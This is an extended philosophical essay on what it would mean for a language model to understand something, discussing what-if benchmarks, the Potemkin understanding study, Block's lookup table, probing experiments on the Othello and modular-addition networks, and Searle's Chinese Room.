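Most items on the list could apply to a machine unchanged. Following an explanation is a problem if "follow" means "understand as one hears it", because the definition is then circular again. The item avoids this only if following is shown by something else, such as pointing to the half of the globe that has summer. "One's own words" is a smaller problem, because a language model learned all its words from other people. But people learn their words from others too, so it seems enough that the explanation isn't a copy.

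James Woodward's work gives a more exact form to the idea of reasoning about similar cases. Woodward (1997) argued that a good explanation places what happened among the things that could have happened, and shows how the outcome depends on the conditions. One of his examples is the electric field near a long charged wire. Its strength E is

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge on each metre of wire, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Anyone who can use the formula can answer a whole range of "what if things had been different?" questions. At twice the distance, for instance, the field would be half as strong.

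We can treat the seasons the same way. At noon the height of the Sun above the horizon is 90 degrees minus the latitude, plus the tilt of the Earth's axis at midsummer or minus it at midwinter. The sunlight that reaches a square metre of flat ground is proportional to the sine of that height, if we ignore the air. At 50 degrees north the heights are 63.4 and 16.6 degrees, and their sines are about 0.89 and 0.29, so noon sunlight is about three times as strong at midsummer as at midwinter. If the axis tilted by only 10 degrees, the heights would be 50 and 30 degrees, the sines about 0.77 and 0.5, and midsummer sunlight only about one and a half times as strong.

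These questions also separate causes from signs. In much of Europe the return of the swallows is a good predictor of warm weather, but keeping them in Africa would not delay the summer. A review of Woodward's *Making Things Happen* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his view as a "manipulability theory", which ties causes and explanations to possible interventions. A system could predict temperatures very well from the swallows and still be wrong about what would happen if someone interfered with the birds.

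Understanding does not always require exact calculation. The philosopher Henk de Regt says that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is consistent, and rests on an intelligible theory. He counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, a physicist can tell without calculating that heating a gas in a sealed box will raise its pressure, because the molecules will move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. By the same criterion, someone who can see at once that a smaller tilt of the Earth's axis means milder winters finds the theory of the seasons intelligible, even if she has forgotten the trigonometry. De Regt offers this as one sufficient condition for intelligibility and leaves room for others.

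The clause about exact calculations is clearly useful for people, because a student can manipulate symbols correctly without knowing what they mean. Its purpose is less clear for a machine, which might easily calculate exactly every time. We probably want to exclude calculation without any sense of what matters, and what-if questions already test for that.

### A benchmark for people and machines

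De Regt and three colleagues have turned these ideas into a proposed test in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024). The test would measure an agent's understanding of a phenomenon by asking three kinds of question.

What-questions ask for information, such as the charge of the electron, and can be answered with a good memory or a web search. Why-questions ask for explanations. Some of them involve a comparison, such as why both hedgehogs and bears hibernate, or why one patient rather than another got better with a treatment. The examiner can choose unusual comparisons whose answers are hard to look up. W-questions rank highest. They consist of Woodward's what-if questions and questions about what would happen if someone intervened.

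W-questions can stay within a formula or go outside it. Barman and colleagues use the example of a weight on a spring. Its period T, the time one bounce takes, is

T = 2π√(m/k)

where m is the mass and k is the stiffness of the spring. If the spring were four times as stiff, the period would be half as long. But they also want to ask what would happen if the spring broke. No value of k gives the answer, and someone who knows only the formula may not notice that it has stopped applying.

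An agent's score depends on how many questions it answers, with different weights for different kinds. Barman and colleagues keep the lower levels because a test of only w-questions would give no points to an agent that can explain a phenomenon but can't yet reason about alternatives to it. They ask scientists in each field to write the questions and to limit how much of the answers anyone can find online.

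One argument for treating people and machines alike is that examiners assess a student by her answers and exercises, and rarely by the mechanisms in her brain. Another is that it's unclear why only one kind of mechanism could produce understanding, so the objection that a language model "only guesses the next word" isn't enough to rule out that it understands. The second argument is good. The first shows less than it seems to, because good answers might be only evidence of understanding, and better evidence about a student than about a machine.

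The proposal also has a small tension. Barman and colleagues deny that understanding requires specific mental representations, but their definition requires the agent to have "a sufficiently complete representation" of the phenomenon. In practice, they avoid the problem by measuring this with what-questions, so that having the representation amounts to being able to give the information.

Barman and colleagues also try to improve on an earlier proposal by Mario Krenn and colleagues that an AI understands a theory if it can teach it. In that test, a referee questions the AI and its human student separately, and the AI passes if the referee finds no difference in quality between their explanations. Barman and colleagues point out that an incompetent teacher and student could pass, because their explanations would be equally bad. They would rather test the student before and after the lessons,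 and test the teacher separately.

### Models that define a concept and misapply it

Using the same test for people and machines relies on an assumption that Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) try to state exactly in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. A short exam can show that a person understands a concept only because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few questions are enough to reveal the misunderstanding.

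"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" formally treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, for example as a real haiku or not. The correct interpretation is called g. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any interpretation a human might have that agrees with g on those questions agrees with g everywhere. A language model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets a keystone right but its interpretation still isn't g. This can happen only if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were all façade.

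Mancoridis and colleagues tested this by using definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2 percent of the definitions right. The researchers then gave each model three kinds of task on the concepts it had defined correctly: deciding whether something was an example of the concept, producing an example that met certain constraints, and editing something so that it became or stopped being an example. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write lines that followed it, and then correctly classified its words as not rhyming.

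The models got about 27.5 percent of the questions on classifying examples wrong. The reported failure rate is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the score so that 1 would correspond to guessing. The 0.40 failure rate reported for producing and editing examples does mean 40 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to produce a correct example 23 percent of the time, and Qwen2-VL failed 62 percent of the time.

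A second experiment tested whether the models at least misunderstood concepts consistently. The researchers asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed it its own answer in a separate query and asked whether this was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 percent of cases (again after undoing the doubling), and OpenAI's o3-mini in less than 2 percent. In a third experiment, models wrote new questions on a topic, answered them, and graded the answers. One model correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if a grandfather of one's father and a grandfather of the other's mother were brothers, but then rejected this answer when grading it.

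The study has no human control group, so it is hard to tell how much these failures count against the models. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, and the rhyming case is convincing. But Strevens's physics student, who learned a rule about forces by rote and misapplies it to new arrangements, looks like a human counterpart. It would help to know how often economics students who can define Pareto optimality misclassify an example. Some of the classification questions used posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts decided which posts showed a given bias, and reasonable people could disagree about some of them.

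One might also object that a definition is a poor keystone. The researchers simulated stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and found that performance on further questions improved only modestly. That answers the objection fairly well. Their formal definition is too strict, though, because a single error anywhere means that the model's interpretation isn't g. By that standard, an expert who once misjudges a slant rhyme doesn't understand slant rhyme. The percentages are more informative than the yes-or-no verdict, but they describe models from 2024 and early 2025, which newer ones have replaced, so they can't be taken as the failure rates of current systems.

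All of this is compatible with the ability account. If anything, the study relies on it, since Mancoridis and colleagues base their conclusion that the models lack understanding on what the models fail to do. The study does give us reason not to infer one ability from another. People who can define a concept can usually use it too, so we often test only whether they can define it, but with a new kind of system we have to test both abilities.

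### A machine with every answer stored

Block argues that a system might have no intelligence at all even if it passed all of these tests and would pass any others we could think of. By "intelligence" he means thought or reason, and his argument applies just as well to understanding.

Block imagines a machine that stores every conversation two parties could type in an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. A very large team of programmers has written these conversations out. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on. The machine will respond sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".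 If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and repeats each one's moves against the other, so the brilliance of his games comes from the grandmasters.

The list would be enormous. Block starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, arbitrarily assumes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences in an hour-long conversation. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. A branching table with one prepared reply to each thing the judge might type would be smaller. If the judge types half the sentences, the table would need replies to about (10¹⁵)⁵⁰, or 10⁷⁵⁰, sequences of remarks.

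McDermott allows the judge longer messages, of up to 500 characters, and estimates very roughly that there are 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn. The observable universe contains only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes, which are cubes far smaller than an atomic nucleus, so the table for a single turn wouldn't fit into it. Fifty turns bring the total to (10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰, or 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. (McDermott writes 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but the slip makes no difference to his argument.)

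Block thinks that even a machine that couldn't exist can refute the view he is attacking, because that view is about what intelligence is. If someone defined a widow as a woman who lives alone, we could refute the definition with an imaginary woman. The same goes for the claim that understanding is the ability to respond sensibly, whatever produces the responses. A defender could add that the responses mustn't come from an impossibly large search, or that they must have some common source, so that the answer about a tilt of 10 degrees isn't independent of the answer about 20. Either addition seems reasonable, but each gives up the original view, as Block says of the search condition, because it concerns what goes on inside the system.

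Other critics dispute the argument itself. Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott isn't sure that it does lack intelligence. A programmer could in principle take a program that models a human mind and convert it automatically into a table that gives the same replies. He says we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program, because the table is only an optimised version of it.

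McDermott's reply makes the toaster comparison seem hasty, but Block's case probably still succeeds against the strongest form of the ability account, which says that understanding is nothing more than giving the right responses. If a program has already worked out every reply, it's natural to say that the thinking happened while somebody was making the table, and that the machine only plays it back.

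The lookup-table argument has much less force against the claim that, among systems that can actually exist, a wide enough ability is excellent evidence of understanding. A language model with a trillion (10¹²) weights can't store 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. If it can respond sensibly to almost anything, it must be using a more compact method than looking up whole conversations. A smaller table is still a practical worry, because a model might store answers to most of the questions examiners actually ask and handle the rest with tricks like those Weizenbaum used.

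### From a finite test to a general ability

Wittgenstein describes another pupil, who has learned to add two. He does it correctly until he reaches 1000 and then writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he thought this was how he had to do it. The rule "add two up to 1000 and four after that" fits everything he wrote earlier. Any series of correct answers, however long, will also fit some rule of this sort that goes wrong later. An essay in Aeon compares this pupil to a real person who writes "wnt" for "went" and goes on leaving out vowels after being corrected.

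Statistics can deal with part of the problem. Suppose an examiner draws 100 questions at random from a large pool and a model gets all of them right. If it were wrong about more than 3 percent of the pool, the chance of a perfect score would be less than 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so its error rate for the pool is probably quite low. But the calculation covers only that pool. If none of the questions in it goes beyond 1000, a perfect score is no evidence about what the pupil will write after 1000.

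The calculation also assumes that the questions are new to the model, and this often isn't safe. Language models train on a large part of the internet, which contains many published tests and their answers. If a share c of the questions was in the training text, and the model simply reproduces those answers, its score s will be

s = c + (1 − c)r

where r is how well it does on the other questions. A model that scores 85 percent on a test of which it has seen 40 percent is getting only 75 percent of the unseen questions right, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85.

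A test can also become less reliable even if its questions never leak. Suppose a company trains twenty versions of a model, each of which would get 70 percent of a very large pool of questions right, and tests them all on the same 100 questions from that pool. Chance alone will typically move a version's score four or five points up or down. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the twenty will typically score nearly 79. If the company picks that version and publishes its score, the figure will be about nine points too high.

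An examiner can remedy both problems by testing the model on new cases where a shortcut would give the wrong answer. For the town at 50 degrees north, the examiner could change the Earth's tilt to 10 degrees. A model that has memorised facts about the real Earth might still answer that midsummer sunlight is three times as strong as midwinter sunlight. For the argument about laws, the examiner could remove the fault but keep the wording similar: every law has a lawmaker, the statutes of France are laws, so the statutes of France have a lawmaker. A chatbot that still objects to the use of "law" has learned to react to a pattern.

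Testing never rules out every deviant rule, in machines or in people. We trust a child who has added two correctly a few dozen times because children hardly ever go on like Wittgenstein's pupil. If Mancoridis and colleagues are right, we don't yet have the same background knowledge about machines, so a machine should have to pass a wider range of tests than a child before we credit it with the same ability. Evidence from inside the network could narrow down which mistakes are likely. We can use such evidence without conceding that understanding is something internal, just as an engineer can examine the structure of a glass to find out how easily it would break without equating its fragility with that structure.

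The most demanding new cases are questions that nobody has answered. Barman and colleagues suggest that scientists list w-questions with unknown answers, like conjectures in mathematics, and score a machine's answers once the correct ones are known. Mathematics suits this test because experts or a proof-checking program can verify a proof without knowing how anyone found it. When an AI system proves a statement that mathematicians had left open, the complete proof can't have been in its training data. Such a proof refutes the claim that these systems can only repeat what people have already written.

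The critic may still have a narrower objection. The proof might combine known techniques in a routine way that nobody had bothered to try, though many human proofs do the same. Or the system might have generated thousands of attempts and used a proof checker to reject all but one. In that case the ability belongs to the generator and the checker together, and by Chen and colleagues' distinctions it would be a mistake to credit it to the language model alone. Another critic, who always said that machines could produce proofs without grasping them, need not change his view.

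An ability theorist would want to keep questioning the system after it has finished the proof. Which assumptions does the proof need? If we drop one of them, is there a counterexample? Does the same method work for a closely related problem, and if not, at which step does it fail? A mathematician who understood her own proof could usually answer some of these questions, and a system that couldn't answer any of them would have proved the theorem without understanding why it is true.

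## Understanding as having an internal model

A mathematician who understands her proof can usually say what would go wrong if we dropped one of its assumptions. A natural explanation is that she has more in her head than the lines she wrote down. On a model account, grasping the proof means having an internal representation of it and being able to use that representation. People's representations are hard to inspect, but researchers can read and change every number in a neural network, so they can test whether it contains a model of something and whether it uses that model.

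### What the representation has to be like

Wilkenfeld (2013), in *Understanding as representation manipulability*, says that to understand something is to have a representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. The manipulation only has to be mental, so a mechanic whose hands no longer work can still understand an engine if she can move its parts in her mind and work out which would jam.

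In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld later tried to say more exactly what a good representation is. He describes a fellow graduate student who memorised a long proof about a system of logic so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. Forgetting even a trivial step would have left him lost. An experienced logician remembers only the general plan of the proof, the rules of the system and some standard methods, and she rebuilds the rest when she needs it. Wilkenfeld holds that being in her position is understanding, not just a result of it.

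His definition is comparative. One person understands an object better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate representation with a shorter description. To measure the description he borrows an idea from statistics:

total length = length of the hypothesis + length of the data, described with the help of the hypothesis

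The hypothesis "they alternate, starting with 0" describes a string of a thousand alternating 0s and 1s almost completely in a few words. For a thousand coin tosses, no hypothesis helps, and one has to store every result. Wilkenfeld thinks compression is valuable partly because it stops us from fitting hypotheses to accidents. A rule that reproduces every random bump in a set of measurements will usually predict the next measurement badly.

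One objection is that a computer can compress a proof by recording which strings of symbols repeat, and this doesn't look like understanding it. Wilkenfeld answers that his account describes what understanding consists in for persons, who could hardly store a proof that way, and he considers the tie to human minds an advantage. This protects his definition, but the definition then doesn't cover machines. I think many readers would find a better answer in his phrase "useful information".

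A compressed file can be used to recover the text of a proof, but it doesn't identify which step would fail if we changed one of the rules.

Dellsén argues in *Beyond Explanation* that to understand a phenomenon is to grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of how it depends on other things and how they depend on it. Such a model could be a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A diagram of the seasons would have an arrow to the summer warmth from the tilt of the Earth's axis, but none from the arrival of the swallows. Knowing where there are no arrows is also part of understanding. Dellsén discusses a system in which an electron goes left or right with equal probability and nothing determines which. Nobody can explain why it went left, but someone who has learned that nothing determines it understands the system better than someone who is still looking for a hidden cause.

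Dellsén holds that understanding comes in degrees, because no model captures everything, and that context decides how much is enough. But he uses "grasp" as a placeholder for whatever relation holds between a mind and its model, and that relation is what is in dispute for machines. Wilkenfeld's emphasis on use suggests one way to specify it. We can then ask whether a machine contains a structure that matches the target, and whether the machine's behaviour depends on that structure.

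### Probes and interventions

As a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a given fact from these numbers. They run the network on many inputs for which they know the answer, record the activations, and adjust the probe until its answers are mostly right. Then they test it on new inputs.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results with a constant:

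score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b the constant. A positive score means "yes". Suppose that there are only two activations, that the weights are 2 and −1, and that the constant is −1. Activations of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the answer is yes. Activations of 1 and 3 give 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so it is no.

An accurate probe shows only that the information is present. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, consider a climate simulation that has no variable for jet streams. A well-informed classifier could still pick out the jet streams from the simulation's numbers, but nobody would conclude that the simulation understands jet streams. A complicated probe may also compute much of the answer itself. One precaution is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, to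 see how much the probe can recover when the network has learned nothing.

A simple probe can accurately read information from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that information. In the same way, a boiler's pressure gauge may be accurate but have no effect on the safety valve. An engineer could check by moving the needle and watching the valve. To run a similar test on a network, researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different reading, let the network finish its computation, and check whether its output changes to match the new reading.

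### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied but not directly which colour is on each.

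Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, such as "E3". Nobody gave the model the rules or told it that the tokens stood for squares on a board. On new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To check that it wasn't just recalling games, they trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02 percent.

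The researchers then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20 percent of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A more complex probe, itself a small network, got as few as 1.7 percent wrong, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network. So training had produced internal activations that carried information about the board.

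The intervention changed the activations until the probe's output for one square changed. For example, in the opening position, Black has discs on D4 and E5, White has discs on D5 and E4, and Black can play C5, D6, E3 or F4. If the disc on E4 were black, E3 and F4 would become illegal because they would no longer trap anything, and C6 would become legal because it would trap the disc on D5 diagonally against the one on E4. A network that relied only on the list of moves would still predict E3 and F4, but one that relied on its representation of the board should drop them and add C6.

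Li and colleagues found the second pattern in their test positions, including some that no legal game could produce. In a later comparison over 1,000 cases, the network's original predictions contained an average of 2.7 wrong or missing moves when judged by the altered board. After the intervention, the average was 0.12.

That comparison comes from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), which also explains why the linear probes had failed. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Linear probes trained on these categories got up to 99.6 percent of the squares right. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc by adding a single list of numbers, the "mine" direction, to the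 activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

This makes the comparison with the climate simulation much less convincing. A linear probe is too simple to reconstruct an Othello board from a list of moves, so the network must have done most of the reconstruction. The accuracy is a little less impressive for whole boards. If errors on the 64 squares were independent, the probes would get the entire board right only about 77 percent of the time (0.996⁶⁴). Some of those errors may be the probes' rather than the network's.

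The finding also holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and found that they learned similar features of the board (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025).

The network has a model of where the discs are, and something like a model of why a move is legal. When Li and colleagues measured how much each square contributed to a prediction of C7, the square that mattered was D6, which held the white disc that the move would flip. This is the kind of dependence relation Dellsén requires. But training on random games doesn't reward learning what makes a legal move a good one, so the network needn't understand Othello as a player does.

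Researchers often call such a representation a "world model". According to *MetaOthello* (2026), recent work has converged on using the term for an internal representation that is sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. A model account needs more than this, because a representation could be sufficient to reconstruct the board even if the network never used it. The Othello interventions go further by testing whether the network uses the representation.

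### A network that adds by rotating

The Othello network keeps track of a changing situation. Another small network seems to have learned a general rule. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained it to do modular addition, which is addition on a loop, like the hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. The network's loop had 113 numbers, so 55 + 71 = 126 became 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, and the network was trained on the answers to only some of them.

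Beckmann and Queloz explain how the trained network finds an answer. It represents each number as an angle, so that a full circle corresponds to 113, and adding two numbers becomes a matter of turning through one angle and then the other. A network can't literally turn anything, but it can use the formulas that give the sine and cosine of a combined angle:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

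sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Adding 9 and 5 on an ordinary clock is a simpler example. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. The cosine and sine of 270 degrees are 0 and −1, and those of 150 degrees are about −0.866 and 0.5. The formulas give a cosine of 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. The network doesn't need to subtract 12, because the sum of the angles, 420 degrees, is the same position on the circle as 60 degrees.

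It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the combined one, so the right answer gets cos 0° = 1. On the clock, the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, get cos 30°, or about 0.87, but with 113 numbers the neighbours get more than 0.998. The network widens the gap by doing the same sum on several circles at once, some of which turn faster. Suppose we add a second circle to the clock, on which each hour counts as 150 degrees. The right answer still scores 1 on it, but its neighbours score cos 150°, or about −0.87, which cancels their score on the first circle. The right answer now has a total of 2, and the best wrong answer has a total of 1. The actual network combined five such circles.

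The network evidently began by memorising answers, because it soon got every sum in its training set right but still failed on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose steeply to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this "grokking", after a word for deep understanding in a novel by Robert Heinlein.

The change happened only when the training included a penalty for large weights, which favours simple methods. At various points during training, the researchers disabled the parts of the network that carried out the rotation and, in a separate test, everything else. They found that the rotation method had formed while the network was still failing on new sums, and that the scores jumped later, as the penalty removed the memorised answers. The sudden improvement in scores on new sums therefore came from a more gradual change inside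 the network. For a while, a network with a working method for addition scored about as low as one that could only remember answers.

This fits Wilkenfeld's idea of compression well, since a short procedure replaced a long list of answers and also produced answers that were never on the list. Beckmann and Queloz go further and say that the circuit meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding in the philosophical literature. That seems too generous, because the hands of a mechanical clock also add by rotating, and nobody thinks that a clock understands addition. The network did learn its method from examples, but an engineer could build an exact copy by hand, and if understanding depends only on the internal model, either both understand addition or neither does.

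A more important limitation is that the network can't do anything else with its model. Someone who understood addition on a loop could say what would change if the loop had 114 numbers, but this network has 113 built into its weights and can't answer that question. If Wilkenfeld's definition applies to machines at all, we can say with some confidence that the network understood these sums better after grokking than before, because the definition is comparative. It is much less clear whether the network understood them well enough for this to count as understanding.

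### Three tiers, and many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz use these experiments in a larger argument that language models can have three kinds of understanding, each building on the one before.

Conceptual understanding is the ability to connect the many ways a thing can appear. One example comes from Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They found a pattern of activity for the Golden Gate Bridge in a 2024 model. The pattern responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest levels only when the bridge was present. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum, the model, asked about its own physical form, answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

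The effect of forcing the pattern to be active is weaker evidence by itself than it sounds, because a pattern that merely made the words "Golden Gate Bridge" more likely might have had the same effect. The evidence is stronger because the same pattern also responds selectively to the bridge under very different descriptions, though whether it is really about the bridge is a further question. The method for finding such patterns has its own problems, and researchers still debate how reliably it identifies the features a model uses.

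State-of-the-world understanding adds factual connections, such as the bridge being in San Francisco. Experiments suggest that certain layers store these links, so that activity representing the bridge produces activity representing the city. A model could presumably store a false link in the same way if its training text repeated the mistake often enough. The Othello network is their example of a model that also updates its facts as the situation changes.

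Principled understanding is a grasp of the rule that unifies many facts, and the modular addition network is the clearest case. Beckmann and Queloz mention similar findings in large commercial models, some of which do ordinary addition with several repeating cycles. Another example is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which rotates an internal count of characters to work out when a line of text is about to end. They call this kind of understanding crystallized, because it is fixed once training stops, and distinguish it from fluid understanding, the ability to find a new principle while working on an unfamiliar problem.

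They also argue that a network doesn't belong to a single tier, because it may use a general rule, a memorised passage and a crude statistical shortcut side by side. Nanda and colleagues found signs of this in Othello. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, which is odd if it works out the moves from the board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that the network switches from its internal model to a shortcut. But when Nanda and colleagues altered the board representation in end games, the predictions still changed to match, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The internal model and the shortcut therefore seem to run together.

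If that's right, a system might understand one question and only appear to understand the next, even when both are about the same subject. This makes it harder for a doctor to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, because finding a good model somewhere in the network doesn't show that the model produced that diagnosis.

The mixture of mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz present as a difference from human thought may be only a difference of degree. Wilkenfeld points out that he has memorised the multiplication table up to 12 and also understands multiplication, because he can rebuild the table by repeated addition. When he says that seven eights are 56, he's probably just remembering it, but we don't conclude that he fails to understand multiplication. It matters more whether he would use the general method if his memory failed or somebody questioned the answer.

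### Good predictions from a bad model

Keyon Vafa's Manhattan network suggests that a network can do a task very well without a coherent model of its subject. It gave good directions but implied streets that don't exist, some of them across Central Park. Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that the network gave him one map when he turned right and a completely different one when he turned left. He thinks such systems memorise a great many rules and apply them as best they can.

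One could reply that a representation doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests* (2023) argues that understanding is the ability to manipulate a representation to satisfy the interests that matter in the context, whether or not the representation is correct. Many underground railway maps distort distances and directions, yet passengers still find their way with them. If all that matters is getting ordinary directions, perhaps the network understood Manhattan well enough.

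The reply would work for a single distorted map, but it doesn't fit what Vafa describes. A passenger can combine two routes on an underground map and get a third that also works. If the map changes with every turn, there may be nothing stable to combine. The network seems to have had many local patterns that usually matched the streets, but not a representation of the city that it could manipulate.

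In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues ran a similar test in physics. They trained a network to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it did this accurately. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had learned this law, a little further training should have been enough to make it output the forces correctly. The forces it gave didn't follow the law, and the formulas that best described them differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

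This is good evidence that the network hadn't learned Newton's law, but not that it had learned only surface patterns. Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately decades before Newton explained them, and he surely understood something about how planets move. The test could also miss a rule that the network did use in its predictions, because further training might not bring it out. A negative result like this is therefore weaker evidence than the positive result for Othello, where changing the representation changed the moves.

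The Othello and Manhattan results don't really conflict. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and the network trained on 20 million games. Whether a network builds a coherent model probably depends on the task, the data and how much a shortcut would hurt its performance. Both results come from small networks that researchers trained for the purpose, so neither is direct evidence of what a commercial chatbot has inside it.

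### Would people pass?

If understanding a city required a complete and consistent map of it, very few people would understand the city they live in. San Diego is east of Reno, but many Americans think it is west because California is west of Nevada. People give good directions through neighbourhoods they couldn't draw, and the distances they estimate between landmarks often don't fit together on any flat map. Keil's subjects, who thought they understood helicopters, would have done badly if asked for a working model.

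So understanding can't require a perfect model, and Dellsén's account doesn't require one. A resident with a patchy map has some understanding of her city, and by the same reasoning a network with a patchy model could have some too. It seems important, though, that the resident can usually correct her map. If we show her that her two routes can't both be right, she can usually see the conflict and fix it, and her later directions will reflect the correction. The Manhattan network, as Vafa describes it, had no single map to correct. A fair comparison would give people and machines the same conflicts to resolve, and would measure both how good each one's model was at the start and how well each repaired it.

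### A correct model that does no work

The opposite case is a system whose excellent model has no effect on what it does. Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, argues that accuracy and the abilities that come with a representation are separate merits of a state of understanding, which suggests that an accurate but unused model would still count as partial understanding. But an encyclopedia contains many accurate representations of chemistry, and we don't say that it understands chemistry even a little. It seems better to say that accuracy adds to understanding only if the system can use the model.

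It is hard to show that a network does not use an internal model, though. If researchers change a representation and the output stays the same, the network may have a second mechanism that gives the same answer, or it may use the representation only for other tasks. The result shows only that the output did not depend on the representation in the cases they tried.

The chatbot's comment on the argument about laws could be an example. Suppose a probe can reliably distinguish the two senses of "law" using the chatbot's activations, but the chatbot accepts the argument anyway. It represents the distinction but doesn't use it, and we would hardly say that it understands why the argument fails. If it finds the fault once the user asks whether a word has changed its meaning, it may have started using the distinction. Researchers could check this by shifting the activations for the second "law"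 towards the sense of a rule that somebody lays down. Read that way, the argument would be valid but its second premise would be false, so a chatbot that was using the distinction should no longer object that the word changes meaning and should reject the premise instead.

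## Whether symbols can mean anything to a machine

Even if researchers showed that the chatbot uses separate internal patterns for the two senses of "law", a critic could ask what makes one pattern about statutes and the other about regularities in nature, when the chatbot has received only strings of tokens. On this view, a system could have every ability on Hills's list and a detailed internal model without knowing what its words are about.

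### The man in the room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responds to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Roger Schank's program at Yale could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't in the story, because the program contained a general description of what happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts claimed that a program like this literally understood the story.

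Searle imagines being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. He follows rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another, purely by their shapes, and for choosing which shapes to pass out of the room. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he passes out answers. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, but he does that by understanding them.

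We can set out the argument like this:

1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, whoever ran it would understand Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. He doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running the right program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Block's objection to his conversation machine was that it looked up its answers. Searle's argument is meant to cover any program, including one that builds an internal model, because a person could follow any program's rules. He later gave the argument a more abstract form, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls his "derivation from axioms". Its axioms are that programs are purely formal, that minds have contents, and that form alone is never enough for content. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality".

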